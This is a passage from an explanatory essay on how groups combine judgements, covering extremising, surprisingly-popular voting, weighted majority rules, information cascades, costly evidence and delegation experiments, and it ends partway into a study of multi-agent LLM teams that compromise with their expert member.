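w = V_group/(V_own + V_group),

where each V is the average squared error of that source. If her typical error is 10 and the group's is 20, she should give her own guess a weight of 400/500, or 80%. Her typical error then falls to about 8.9. Full deference would have doubled it to 20.

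Decentralised groups aren't always best, though. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Decentralised groups did better when the first guesses roughly followed a bell curve, but centralised ones did better when a few guesses were enormous. Enormous guesses distort an average, but a randomly chosen hub is unlikely to have made one.

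### Better rules than averaging

An average of probabilities can be too cautious. Suppose three doctors think a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not. Each sees the result of a different test and puts the chance at 70%, so the average is 70%. Each result moved the odds from even to 70/30, multiplying them by 7/3. If the tests go wrong independently, a doctor who saw all three results would multiply the odds by 7/3 three times, giving 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If the three doctors had all read the same test result, the right answer would still be 70%.

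Forecasting researchers call it extremising when they push an average probability towards 0 or 1 to allow for separate evidence. One way to do it is to raise the odds to a power a:

new odds = (p/(1 − p))^a.

In the doctors' case, a is 1 if they share all their evidence and 3 if they share none. With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. Whoever combines the probabilities can't tell from them alone how much evidence the forecasters share, so a has to be estimated, for example from past forecasts. If the estimate is too high, the group's forecast becomes overconfident.

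The three doctors all give the same figure, so their prediction diversity is zero and their average is no better than any one doctor's figure. But the diversity theorem limits only what an average can achieve. As a group, the doctors still know more than any one of them, because they hold different evidence.

If the doctors compare notes first, each ends up with a considered belief of 93%. Someone who mistakes these for judgements the doctors made separately and extremises them again gets 99.95%, because this counts every test three times.

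Another method can find the right answer when most people are wrong, which a majority vote can't do even if everyone votes independently. Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking people what they think the answer is and how many others they expect to agree. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It is the best-known city in the state, so 65 say "yes". The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg. Those who say "yes" expect 90% of people to agree with them. Those who say "no" realise that many people will make this mistake, and expect 70% to say "yes". The average prediction is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 70% = 83% "yes" and 17% "no". "No" gets 35% of the votes, about twice as many as predicted, so the method picks it.

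The method works here because people who know the answer can also imagine the mistake, while those who make the mistake don't notice it. But some false beliefs follow the same pattern. Suppose 5% of people think the Moon landings were faked and expect 20% to agree with them, while everyone else expects 2% to think so. The average prediction is 2.9%, less than the actual 5%, so "faked" is surprisingly popular. The method is therefore safer on questions where a minority is likely to have real knowledge than on questions where a minority is likely to believe a conspiracy theory.

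It also depends on people reporting their own judgements. If the 35 who know about Harrisburg deferred to the majority before voting, all 100 would say yes, and no calculation could recover the right answer.

### Whether diversity beats ability

Page and the economist Lu Hong also proved that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best ones. The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses this result to argue for a more open democracy. In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) rejects both the theorem's usual interpretation and Landemore's use of it.

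One of Romaniega's examples, with names added here, shows how the theorem works. A problem has four possible answers (a, b, c and d) with values from 0.25 to 1. The table shows which answer each person moves to from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.5 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Ida reaches an average value of 0.75, while Jon and Kim each reach 0.69. Members of a group take turns until nobody can improve the answer. Three copies of Ida do no better than one, because they all get stuck at b. Jon and Kim together always reach at least c, which gives an average of 0.81. Ida and Jon together always reach d.

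Romaniega objects that the result is built into the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes a single best performer and allows unlimited copies of each person, so its group of "the best" consists of copies of one person. It also assumes that nobody makes an answer worse and that any imperfect answer can be improved by someone. A large enough random group then contains every kind of solver and always finds the best answer, unanimously. With assumptions he considers more realistic, such as no copies, he proves the opposite, that ability beats diversity.

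The mathematician Abigail Thompson had criticised the theorem earlier, and several writers defended it against her, partly by defending Hong and Page's computer simulations. The theorem is right that adding people who get stuck in the same places as the others is useless, which is also why five of Daoust's regular jurors did hardly better than one. Experts who trained together may resemble one another enough for this to matter. But the theorem is no reason to prefer random people to experts who think differently from one another.

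The solvers in the theorem can also all recognise a better answer when one of them finds it, even if the others could not have found it themselves. The first puzzle casts doubt on this ability. In a real group, Jon might talk Ida out of d.

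## A quiz team that trusts its captain

People often can't tell whether somebody else's answer is better than theirs, and know only that it comes from a more reliable person. Skipper invents a television quiz, GroupWise, to show how trusting that person can hurt a team. Two teams of 99 people answer yes-or-no questions. Each team's captain has sixty seconds to write down an answer. The other 98 members see it and then write down their own, and the answer with the most votes becomes the team's. The two captains are equally reliable, and the other members are all less reliable than the captains but as reliable as each other. On one team, the Humbleteers, everyone trusts the captain's judgement more than their own and votes the way the captain did. On the other, the Intransigents, everyone ignores what the others think.

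The Humbleteers are right exactly as often as their captain. If captains are right 80% of the time and ordinary members 60%, the team scores 80%. The Intransigents need 50 correct votes out of 99. When their captain is right, 49 of the other 98 are enough, and when he is wrong they need 50. If M is the number of ordinary members who are right, the team's chance is

0.8 × P(M ≥ 49) + 0.2 × P(M ≥ 50) = 0.8 × 0.982 + 0.2 × 0.971 ≈ 98%.

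So the Intransigents win easily. But if captains are right 90% of the time and members only 55%, the same calculation gives the Intransigents about 86%, and the Humbleteers win with 90%.

Condorcet's jury theorem explains both results. When members are right 60% of the time, about 59 of the 98 should be right, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the expected number is two standard deviations above half. At 55%, the expected number is about 54, only one standard deviation above half. A larger team would help because the expected lead over half grows in proportion to the number of members, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. A majority vote of about 160 independent members who are each right 55% of the time would match a captain who is right 90% of the time.

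Skipper calculates when copying the captain is better for teams of 99. If members are right 55% of the time, copying him is better when he is right more than about 86% of the time. If he is right 80% of the time, copying him is better only when members are right less than about 54% of the time.

Real teams are more mixed than this. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, proved that if everyone is right at least half the time, the majority is right at least as often as the average member. But the best member, such as a good captain, can still be right more often than the majority.

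### Voting against one's own belief

Skipper's solution is for the Humbleteers to stop voting for what they believe. In the first case, captains are right 80% of the time and members 60%. Suppose a member thinks the answer is yes, then sees that her captain wrote no. His answer favours no by 4 to 1 and hers favours yes by 1.5 to 1, so, weighing both answers, she should think no is about 73% likely. Under Skipper's proposal she still votes yes, because that is her own judgement. When the team's answer comes out, she can believe that instead, since it is right 98% of the time.

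If all the Humbleteers do this, they score as well as the Intransigents. They also end each round better informed, because an Intransigent who never listens is right only 60% of the time, even after his team has found the answer.

Skipper doesn't think voters should ignore everything they hear. If each member had a separate, highly reliable adviser who didn't vote, ignoring the advisers would be foolish. His most interesting case lies between separate advisers and a single shared one. A hundred voters, each right 55% of the time, are divided into pairs, and each pair shares an adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the voters ignore the advisers, they reach a correct majority about 82% of the time. If they follow the advisers, the two members of each pair always vote the same way, so the group is equivalent to only 50 independent voters, but each is right 90% of the time. Skipper puts the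 group's chance of a correct majority at 99.9%, but it is higher than that, because 50 such voters would fail to reach one only about once in a trillion questions.

Skipper concludes that voters should ignore advice only when the harm from losing independence outweighs the benefit of greater reliability. With these numbers, even a single adviser shared by all 100 voters would be worth following, because 90% is better than 82%. He admits that the comparison may be much harder in real life, where voters aren't given the percentages.

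### Thinking for oneself as a public service

Hazlett had already argued that a group benefits when its members think for themselves. In one of his examples, you win a raffle and the prize is to learn whether Goldbach's conjecture (the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is true. A mathematician can tell you, or you can take a serum that lets you understand the proof just as quickly. Hazlett expects many people to choose the serum.

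Some philosophers consider this preference selfish or egotistical. In *The Social Value of Non-Deferential Belief* (2016), Hazlett replies that it benefits other people. Like the hostages who do their own sums, a voter who works things out for himself makes the group's answer more reliable. The argument doesn't apply to children, who don't vote, or to advice from people outside the electorate. Hazlett thinks that incompetent voters should rely on somebody competent or abstain. He asks people to check what experts say when that is convenient, not to ignore them.

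Skipper's remedy weakens Hazlett's argument, because a majority needs only the votes to be independent, and a voter could believe her neighbours and still vote on her own judgement. But Hazlett is right that the preference is useful. Someone content to be told the answer may never form a judgement of her own, and then she has nothing independent to report.

In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén makes the corresponding case for experts. He allows an expert to believe whatever her total evidence supports, and that evidence includes her colleagues' opinions. But when she speaks as an expert, he wants her to report what she concludes without relying on those opinions. A doctor giving a second opinion does this when she sets aside the first doctor's diagnosis and goes only by the symptoms and test results. Jurors do something similar when they disregard hearsay that may still affect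 what they privately believe. Experts may still persuade one another with arguments, since being persuaded by an argument isn't deference.

Outsiders benefit when experts judge independently, because their agreement is then better evidence. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time about hypotheses that are as likely to be true as false. If they judge independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8%, so when they agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. If two of them always copy the third, they agree on everything but are right only 80% of the time.

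Dellsén proves a more general result. He measures the dependence between experts as

D = P(all accept the hypothesis) / (product of each one's probability of accepting it).

In the example, D is 0.26/0.125 = 2.08 for the independent experts and 0.5/0.125 = 4 for the copiers. If two groups are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis when it is true, and their members are individually equally likely to accept it, then agreement is better evidence in the group with the lower D. But the copiers are more likely than the independent experts to agree on a true hypothesis (80% against 51.2%, a factor of 1.56). Dellsén shows that the independent experts' agreement is still better evidence if the ratio of the copiers' D to theirs is larger than this factor, and here it is 1.92.

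The main drawback is that independent experts agree less often. In the example they are unanimous on only 52% of hypotheses, so a government that waits for a consensus will often not get one. Dellsén accepts that reaching agreement quickly can sometimes matter more.

Low dependence alone doesn't make agreement trustworthy. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) imagine three voters, one of whom is certain to be wrong, though nobody knows which. If the other two are each right 90% of the time, a randomly chosen voter is right 60% of the time. A unanimous verdict is always wrong, because the three can never all be right. Yet their majority is right 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. Independent voters do better than voters who copy each other, but voters who tend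 to make different mistakes can do better still.

### Giving the captain eleven votes

The Humbleteers let the captain decide everything, and the Intransigents give him one vote out of 99. *Ranking of weighted majority rules* describes these as the two extremes of weighted voting, in which some people's votes count for more than others'. Weights between these extremes usually work better.

Shapley and Grofman give the best weights for independent voters when both answers are equally likely beforehand. Someone who is right with probability p should get a vote of weight

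w = log(p/(1 − p)).

Each independent opinion multiplies the odds that an answer is right, as the three doctors' test results did. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the opinions can be added up as weighted votes. A person who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as a "no".

In the second quiz, the captain's opinion multiplies the odds by 90/10 = 9, and a member's multiplies them by 55/45 = 1.22. Since log 9 is about 11 times log 1.22, the captain should have 11 votes. The team overrules him only when at least 55 of the 98 members disagree with him. In 1,000 questions, the members would correct about 45 of his 100 mistakes and overturn about 16 of his 900 right answers. The team would be right about 929 times, more often than either the Humbleteers or the Intransigents.

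| Voting rule | Captain 80%, members 60% | Captain 90%, members 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone copies the captain | 80% | 90% |
| Everyone has one vote | 98% | 86% |
| Weighted votes | 98% | 93% |

In the first quiz, the captain's answer should count as only about 3.4 votes, which hardly changes the score. A team that can give his vote more weight therefore doesn't have to choose between trusting him and ignoring him. In the second quiz, the team should let him decide every answer only if he makes fewer than one mistake in about 350 million questions.

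In a small group, though, the best rule may be to let one person decide. If three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, the third has more weight than the other two combined. If the first person improves to 65%, the first two together outweigh the third, and the best rule becomes a simple majority, which is right 72% of the time.

Weighting votes can be difficult in practice because people often don't know how reliable each voter is. Feld and Grofman study equal votes for this reason, and because they consider weighting impractical in many cases. But the weights don't have to be exact. If the team in the second quiz gave its captain 5 votes or 21 instead of 11, it would still be right about 91% of the time. Copying is a more serious problem. If members copy the captain's answer, his opinion counts again in each of their votes, and changing the weight of his own vote can't correct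 that. Weighted voting therefore depends on members reporting their own judgement, as Skipper's remedy does.

### The case for modesty

Defenders of epistemic modesty think people should defer far more than they do. In the strong version, you should give your own opinion no more weight than that of any equally good judge, and less than that of a better one.

The argument rests on symmetry. Suppose two equally good nurses estimate the chance that a patient will need surgery, one at 80% and the other at 40%. An outsider who knows nothing else about the patient has no reason to favour either nurse, so he might settle on 60%. The first nurse knows that her colleague is just as good and has seen the same patient. If she sticks to 80%, she is favouring an estimate merely because it is hers. Her reasons don't justify this, because they have already gone into her estimate, just as her colleague's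 have gone into his. The argument is stronger with more judges, because their independent errors partly cancel out.

Critics point out that experts are sometimes wrong and outsiders right, but this doesn't help anyone who can't tell in advance which outsiders to believe. A better objection is that modesty seems to undermine itself. Most philosophers who study disagreement reject the strong version, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and become less modest. Defenders of modesty can exempt beliefs about modesty itself, though this looks like special pleading.

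It can also be hard to decide whose opinions to count. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion are theists, so a modest person gets different answers about God depending on which group she asks. *Ingroup Deference*, an essay on when communities should trust their own members, adds that there is no agreed rule for giving everyone's judgement equal weight. It recommends finding out what people have learned as well as what they believe. In its main example, half the population initially gives a claim a probability of 1/3 and the other half 1/2. A researcher investigates and ends up at 1/2. If you know she started at 1/3, you know she found evidence worth an increase of 1/6. If you don't know where she started, she is eight times as likely to have started at 1/2 and found nothing as to have started at 1/3, so you should raise your own estimate by only 1/54.

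These objections count against simple averaging more than against deferring. A Humbleteer who thinks yes when her captain says no would be foolish to be more confident of yes than of no. Skipper and Dellsén can agree, because they are advising her on what to report, while the case for modesty is about what she should believe.

Modest people even need others to report the judgements they formed on their own. Suppose the second nurse moves from 40% to 60% after hearing the first nurse's 80%, and tells a third nurse only the new figure. The third nurse, whose own estimate is 40%, averages 80%, 60% and 40% and gets 60%. The average of the three original estimates is 53%. Hers is higher because she has counted part of the first nurse's opinion twice.

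### Whether members can report what they thought

Skipper assumes that a Humbleteer who has seen the captain's answer may still remember what she thought before. But she may not have thought anything before she saw it, or may remember favouring his answer when she didn't. Skipper's remedy works badly if either happens even fairly often. The table shows how often the team in the first quiz is right if everyone has one vote and each member has a certain chance of unknowingly adopting the captain's answer as her own judgement.

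| Chance that a member adopts the captain's answer | Team is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 86% |
| 30% | 81% |

When members copy the captain 30% of the time, the team does hardly better than if everyone always copied him. The members rarely outvote him when he is wrong, because copying his answer lowers the expected share of correct votes among them from 60% to 42%. The simplest protection is for members to write down their answers during the captain's sixty seconds, before they see his.

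Members must also be willing to report honestly, and List and Pettit call truthful reporting a crucial assumption. Equal votes give a member a reason to misreport even when everybody wants the team to win. In the second quiz, a member's vote changes the result only when the other 98 votes, including the captain's, split 49 to 49. If the captain says yes and she thinks no, then 48 members agree with him and 50, counting her, disagree. The two extra opinions against him each divide the odds that he is right by 1.22, which lowers them from 9 to 1 to about 6 to 1. He is still probably right, so if everyone else votes honestly, she helps the team by voting with him. If every member reasons this way, they all copy him.

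Weighted voting removes this reason to misreport, because when the captain already has the right number of votes, misreporting in effect replaces the best voting rule with a worse one.

A team could also give the captain the right weight by letting members hand him their votes. If 10 of the 98 did so in the second quiz, he would have 11 votes and the team would be right about 93% of the time. If 30 did so, he would have 31. The team could then overrule him only if at least 50 of the remaining 68 disagreed, and its accuracy would fall back to 90%.

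Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested whether people delegate in moderation. In a laboratory, participants received clues to the right answer, knew how reliable their own and the experts' clues were, and could either vote or hand their vote to an expert. The researchers had proved that, with more than one non-expert, some delegation can always improve on having everyone vote. But participants delegated two to three times as often as they should have under the theory. In three of four comparisons, their groups did worse than groups in which everyone voted, though the differences were not statistically significant.

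The researchers used their 240 group decisions to simulate many more, to get a clearer comparison. When delegation and voting by everyone gave different answers, voting by everyone was right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants who could abstain instead of delegating did so about as often as they should. Voting by everyone was right only slightly more than a third of the time when its answer differed from the one reached with abstention.

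One possible explanation is that someone who learns that her clue is 55% reliable and an expert's is 70% simply compares the two numbers. Delegating would be right if she and the expert were the only people involved, but she forgets that others may be delegating too. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without such numbers, in which people watched moving dots for one second and judged whether they were drifting left or right. The experts were those who had recently done best. People still delegated much more often than they abstained, so the numbers can't be the whole explanation. This time, groups did best when everyone voted, slightly worse with abstention and worst with delegation.

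## When copying the crowd pays better than looking

The members of Skipper's quiz teams and the participants in the delegation experiments all got a judgement or a clue without having to collect evidence. Outside these settings, evidence usually takes time or money to collect, and someone who plans to copy the group has little reason to collect it. This makes the second puzzle harder, because people who copy may have no judgement of their own to report. A group can also waste evidence that its members already hold if they act one after another.

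### The first three people in a queue

Suppose people choose in turn between two restaurants, one of which is better. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Economists showed in the early 1990s that such people can slide into an information cascade, a run of choices in which each person rationally copies earlier ones and ignores their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, go through the first few people:

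1. Ann has only her hint, so she follows it.
2. Bob can infer Ann's hint from her choice. If his own hint agrees, he joins her. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob chose differently, Carol knows that their hints cancel out, so she follows her own. If they chose the same restaurant, she joins them whatever her hint.

Carol is right to ignore her hint in the last case. Ann's choice makes the odds 2 to 1 in favour of her restaurant. Bob's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He joins Ann five times in six if she is right and four times in six if she is wrong, so his choice multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 2.5 to 1. A contrary hint halves them to 1.25 to 1, which still favours the restaurant Ann and Bob chose. Everyone behind Carol knows she would have copied whatever her hint was, so her choice gives them no information and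 they copy too.

The table shows how often this goes wrong.

| Ann's hint | Bob's hint | Both choose the better restaurant | Both choose the worse one | They split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 4/9 | 0 | 0 |
| right | wrong | 1/9 | 0 | 1/9 |
| wrong | right | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| wrong | wrong | 0 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Total | | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |

After a split, Carol and the person behind her start again with the same chances. Right and wrong cascades therefore occur in the ratio 5 to 2, so the crowd locks onto the better restaurant 71% of the time, hardly more often than one person with one hint would choose it. If 101 people pooled their hints and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

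The evidence behind the queue stays at 2.5 to 1 whether three people are in it or three thousand. A single newspaper review favouring the other restaurant can therefore break the cascade, even if the review is no more reliable than a hint. It lowers the odds to 1.25 to 1, so the next person whose hint agrees with the review will choose the other restaurant.

A review can also make the crowd less accurate. Suppose a critic who is right 68% of the time publishes before Ann chooses. The review is slightly better evidence than any one hint, so Ann and everyone else follow it. No hint influences a choice, so the crowd is right 68% of the time instead of 71%.

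Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a case with higher stakes, in which patients turn down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients on the waiting list refused them.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997 on students at the University of Virginia. The students took turns guessing which of two urns the experimenters were using. Before guessing, each student privately saw one ball drawn from that urn and knew what the earlier students had guessed. Anderson and Holt concluded that people generally followed others when it was rational to do so.

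Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, looked more closely at the data. In half of the sessions, one ball in seven was type b in the first urn and two in seven in the second. Correct use of probability (Bayes' rule) matched 78.8% of the guesses in these sessions, and following one's own ball matched 71.8%. The two rules often give the same answer, so the hard cases are more informative. A b ball doubles the odds of the second urn, while any other ball multiplies the odds of the first by only 6/5, so one b outweighs three of the others. In 79 guesses, counting balls gave a different answer from Bayes' rule. Of these guesses, 39 agreed with Bayes' rule and 52 with the student's own ball, including 21 that agreed with both.

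Huck and Oechssler's own experiment had prompted this closer look. They had put a cascade problem in the final exam of an economics course, worth about 5% of the grade, and told the 63 students that everyone before them had reasoned correctly. In two versions, the right answer was to ignore their own signal, and only 13 of 42 students did. In the third, the right answer was to follow it, and 16 of 21 did.

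These mistakes would matter little outside an exam, because in the two versions that students mostly got wrong, the right answer had only a 51% or 54% chance of success. The results show that students struggle with Bayes' rule, but not that they would refuse to follow a crowd that had much stronger evidence.

### What happens when evidence costs something

Suppose each hint costs a few pence. Ann buys one, because otherwise she would be guessing. Bob doesn't, because a hint that agreed with Ann's choice wouldn't change his, and one that disagreed would only leave him undecided. He is right two times in three with or without it. Everyone behind him can reason the same way, and the whole queue then depends on Ann's hint. List and Pettit worried about this kind of free-riding.

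This can happen without a fixed order. In Curty and Marsili's *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game* (2006), players choose between looking for evidence and copying others. The version of the game in *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2020) has 2,000 players who forecast a yes-or-no event. Informed players look for evidence and are right 52% of the time. Followers start with a random guess. Then, one at a time, they look at 11 other players and adopt the majority's forecast, repeating this until the forecasts settle.

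A lone follower is right more often than the people she copies, because she goes with the majority of 11 informed players, which is right about 55% of the time. Adding followers improves their results at first, because each also copies other followers, who are right more often than the informed players. Followers are right more than 80% of the time when half of the players follow, according to a rough calculation from the game's equations.

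But followers add no evidence. When there are too many of them, a chance majority among their random guesses can outweigh the informed players and spread to almost everyone. When 90% of players follow, followers are right only about 60% of the time, and when everyone follows, they are right half the time.

Players who care only about being right will switch from looking to following as long as followers are right more often. They stop when followers are right 52% of the time, the same as players who look, which leaves roughly 40 of the 2,000 still looking. Almost everybody then makes the same forecast, and Curty and Marsili show that it is wrong as often as a single informed player's would be. Individuals are right as often as they would be if copying were impossible, but the group does worse, because the majority would have been right about 96% of the time if all 2,000 had looked and voted.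 Step 4 of the second argument, that the group's opinion is no better than any member's, is now true even of members' own judgements.

Anthropologists call a similar result Rogers' paradox. In a model that Rogers published in 1988, copying saves people the effort of trial and error but may leave them with outdated habits. Copiers spread until they do no better than people who find things out for themselves, so a population with culture ends up no fitter than one without it. Later models avoid this by letting people copy first and experiment if the result disappoints them. People can do this with a canoe, because a bad one leaks, but not with a forecast, which they can't check until it is too late to change it.

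Curty and Marsili compare their game with a survey of analysts who forecast company earnings between 1987 and 2004. The analysts' forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual results. Copying would explain this, but so would reading the same company reports and making the same mistakes.

Informed players lose their audience even when followers keep score. De Courson and colleagues tried a version in which followers track the records of the people they listen to, sometimes drop the worst, and tend to replace them with popular players. Informed players forecast independently, so their scores vary more than followers' scores, which rise and fall together. The worst score on a follower's list therefore often belongs to an informed player who has had bad luck. As followers stop listening to informed players, their own accuracy falls to about 50%.

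### Why anyone researches a share

Investors face the same choice. If a share's price already reflected everything that anyone could find out about the company, an analyst who spent £10,000 on research would learn only what she could infer from the price for free. Nobody would pay for research, and then the price would have no research to reflect. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz concluded in 1980 that prices must stay wrong by enough to repay the people who investigate.

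They thought the remaining error could be small. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who worked on the study with de Courson, doubts this. In *Cultural diversity*, he sides with the economist Fischer Black, who thought market prices were within a factor of two of the true value. A share worth £10 might then sell for anything from £5 to £20.

Trade between investors is also hard to explain. Suppose Tom offers Una a share for £10, and both want only to make money. His offer is evidence that he knows something bad about the company. If the two started with the same beliefs and reason perfectly, Una will refuse any price that Tom is willing to accept. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this, the no-trade theorem, in 1982.

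People do trade, so they must differ in more than their evidence. Mailath and Samuelson (2018), in *The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd*, assume that people have different models of the world. They find that the differences that make trade possible usually prevent the market from combining everyone's information perfectly. Suppose a ticket pays out if two coins both land heads. Tom thinks only the first coin matters, and Una thinks only the second does. Each knows from past records that the ticket pays half the time when his or her coin lands heads. If both coins land heads, the ticket is certain to pay, but Tom and Una both put the chance at 50%, so any average of their opinions is also 50%. Telling each other what they saw wouldn't help, because each thinks the other's coin is irrelevant. Mailath and Samuelson find that a crowd does much better when enough of its members interpret evidence in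 similar ways.

### Paying people to look

The most direct remedy is to reward people for gathering evidence. De Courson and colleagues point out that informed traders can profit by acting before everyone else. If a correct forecast is worth 1 to a follower and 1.2 to an informed player who acts early, and research costs 0.05, the informed player earns 1.2 × 0.52 − 0.05 = 0.574 on average. Players stop switching when followers are right 57.4% of the time instead of 52%, so the informed players' extra reward also helps followers.

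An employer who wants to pay for research has to tell it from copying. In the original game, researchers and copiers both end up right 52% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy would reward copying as much as research.

Informed players disagree with the crowd more often than followers do, which helps to tell them apart. De Courson and colleagues therefore let some followers favour sources with unusual opinions, and rewarded every player for having an audience, as a consultant earns fees or a professor gains prestige. They then let successful strategies spread. If an audience was worth too little, the informed players died out. If it was worth too much, the followers who liked originality died out because they were less popular themselves, and the informed players then lost their audience. At values in between, informed players, followers who liked original sources and ordinary followers all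 survived. The followers were again right more often than the informed players, who made up for it by being more popular.

When the researchers added players who faked originality by taking the less popular side, and informed players were right only 52% of the time, the fakers spread and rewarding originality no longer helped. The benefit returned when the event was easier to forecast, because a player who always opposes a usually correct majority is usually wrong. If honest forecasters are right 70% of the time and fakers 30%, the expected gap in their accuracy reaches twice its standard error after about 11 forecasts. At 52% and 48%, it takes about 1,250. Rewarding originality is therefore more promising in weather forecasting than in finance, where predictions are barely better than chance. These results come from simulations, and de Courson and colleagues knew of no experiment that had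 tested whether people prefer independent-minded sources in this way.

### Collecting answers before anyone sees the consensus

A group can also hide its members' answers from one another until all are final. This solves the problem in the restaurant example, since all 101 hints would count. Courts have long used a weaker form of this method. According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority so that juniors couldn't copy their elders. Bikhchandani and colleagues warn that cascades still tend to form quickly under this order, unless each later judge knows more than all the earlier ones combined.

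Secrecy alone doesn't help people who have no evidence to report. If 40 of the 2,000 players look and the other 1,960 submit random guesses, the majority is right only about 51% of the time.

But secrecy also changes the incentive to look. If players earn a prize for a correct sealed answer and have no consensus to copy, looking is the only way to beat a coin toss. It is worthwhile if it costs less than the value of the extra two percentage points of accuracy. If everyone looks, the majority reaches 96%, and people can safely adopt its answer afterwards. The prize must depend on the sealed answer, though, because someone who only wants to know the truth can submit a guess and wait for the result.

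### Sharing evidence with like-minded people

A cascade forms because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. Letting everyone share as much evidence as possible can also backfire, as Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) found in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*. They simulated 100 agents trying to work out which of two claims, A or B, is true. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence of known reliability, on average right about 59% of the time. The agents then meet in pairs, honestly share their best evidence, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

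The researchers varied how many pieces of evidence an agent could pass on at each meeting and how strongly agents preferred partners with similar beliefs. When agents mixed freely and could share a lot of evidence, they converged on the truth. When they could share a lot but mostly met like-minded partners, they split into two confident camps, one of which was wrong. When they could share only a little, the results were moderate regardless of whom they met.

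The agents are less ideal than the title suggests. They choose which evidence to send in proportion to their beliefs, so an agent that is 80% confident of B and can send ten pieces will send eight for B and two for A, if it has that many of each. The recipient treats these as ten ordinary observations. A better reasoner would allow for how the sender chose them, as a juror allows for the fact that a prosecutor picks which witnesses to call.

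The harm is also limited to some conditions. Averaged over all settings, the ability to share more evidence improved the population's beliefs. Even in the worst conditions, agents usually ended up somewhat better informed than when they started. The results were weaker when the initial evidence was more reliable, because fewer agents began with the wrong answer and groups that held it were harder to sustain. The study gives good reason to worry about whom people exchange evidence with, but little reason to restrict how much they exchange in a group that mixes freely.

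### Whether people copy too little

All these models predict too much copying, but experiments mostly find too little. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) combined 13 cascade experiments. The average participant went against her own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, although she should have done so at anything above even odds. When following others was the better choice, participants did so only 44% of the time.

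Part of this came from the method, because Weizsäcker estimated the reliability of the signals from the data, although the experimenters had set it themselves and told the participants. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) used the true values on a similar collection of 30,683 decisions. They found that people followed others in 60% of the cases where they should have, and needed odds of about 1.6 to 1 before doing so. Even so, participants earned 87% of what the best choices would have earned them in those cases.

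People also hold on to their own numerical estimates. In *Developmental differences in social information use under uncertainty*, 132 participants estimated percentages and could revise after seeing a peer's answer. They gave the peer's estimate an average weight of 0.37. A weight of 0.5 would be best if the participant and the peer were equally reliable and made independent errors.

Someone who stubbornly follows her own hint can help the people behind her, even if she chooses slightly worse herself. In the restaurant queue, suppose everyone follows their own hint unless the odds against it are more than 1.6 to 1, and everyone knows this. Bob then never tosses a coin, so his choice always reveals his hint. A cascade starts only when one restaurant is two hints ahead, and it is right 80% of the time instead of 71%. If people hold out until the odds exceed 2 to 1, one restaurant has to be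 three hints ahead, and the cascade is right 89% of the time. But someone who follows her hint when the odds against it are exactly 2 to 1 is right only one time in three, while copying would make her right two times in three.

De Courson and colleagues suggest that people cling to their own views partly because independent thinkers gain influence. But most of these experiments gave participants their signals for free. They show that people are reluctant to discard evidence they already have, not that people would pay for evidence when they could copy someone else. In the game with 2,000 players, a follower who sticks to her first guess contributes a guess no better than a coin toss.

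## Teams of AI agents, and people who all ask the same AI

Experiments on people can show that they copy too much or too little, but seldom show why. AI agents are easier to study, because a researcher can decide which agent knows what, tell the others who the expert is, and read everything they write to one another. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) did all of this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* and found that the agents listened to their expert but then compromised between the expert's view and their own. This is the opposite of the failure in the quiz team, Skipper's Humbleteers, whose members copied their captain.

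### Meeting the expert halfway

Three of the tasks come from psychology experiments on human teams. In two, the team ranks 15 items by how useful they would be in an emergency, which is a crash landing on the Moon in one task and a fire on a yacht in the other. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Each team has four agents (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini or two of each), and one of them receives the expert information behind the correct ranking. The agents first answer alone, then talk for four rounds and vote on a final ranking.

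The table shows the average error, where a ranking's error is the total number of places its items are from their correct positions. A random ranking of 15 items would have an error of about 75.

| Task | Expert alone | Team not told who the expert is | Team told who the expert is | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
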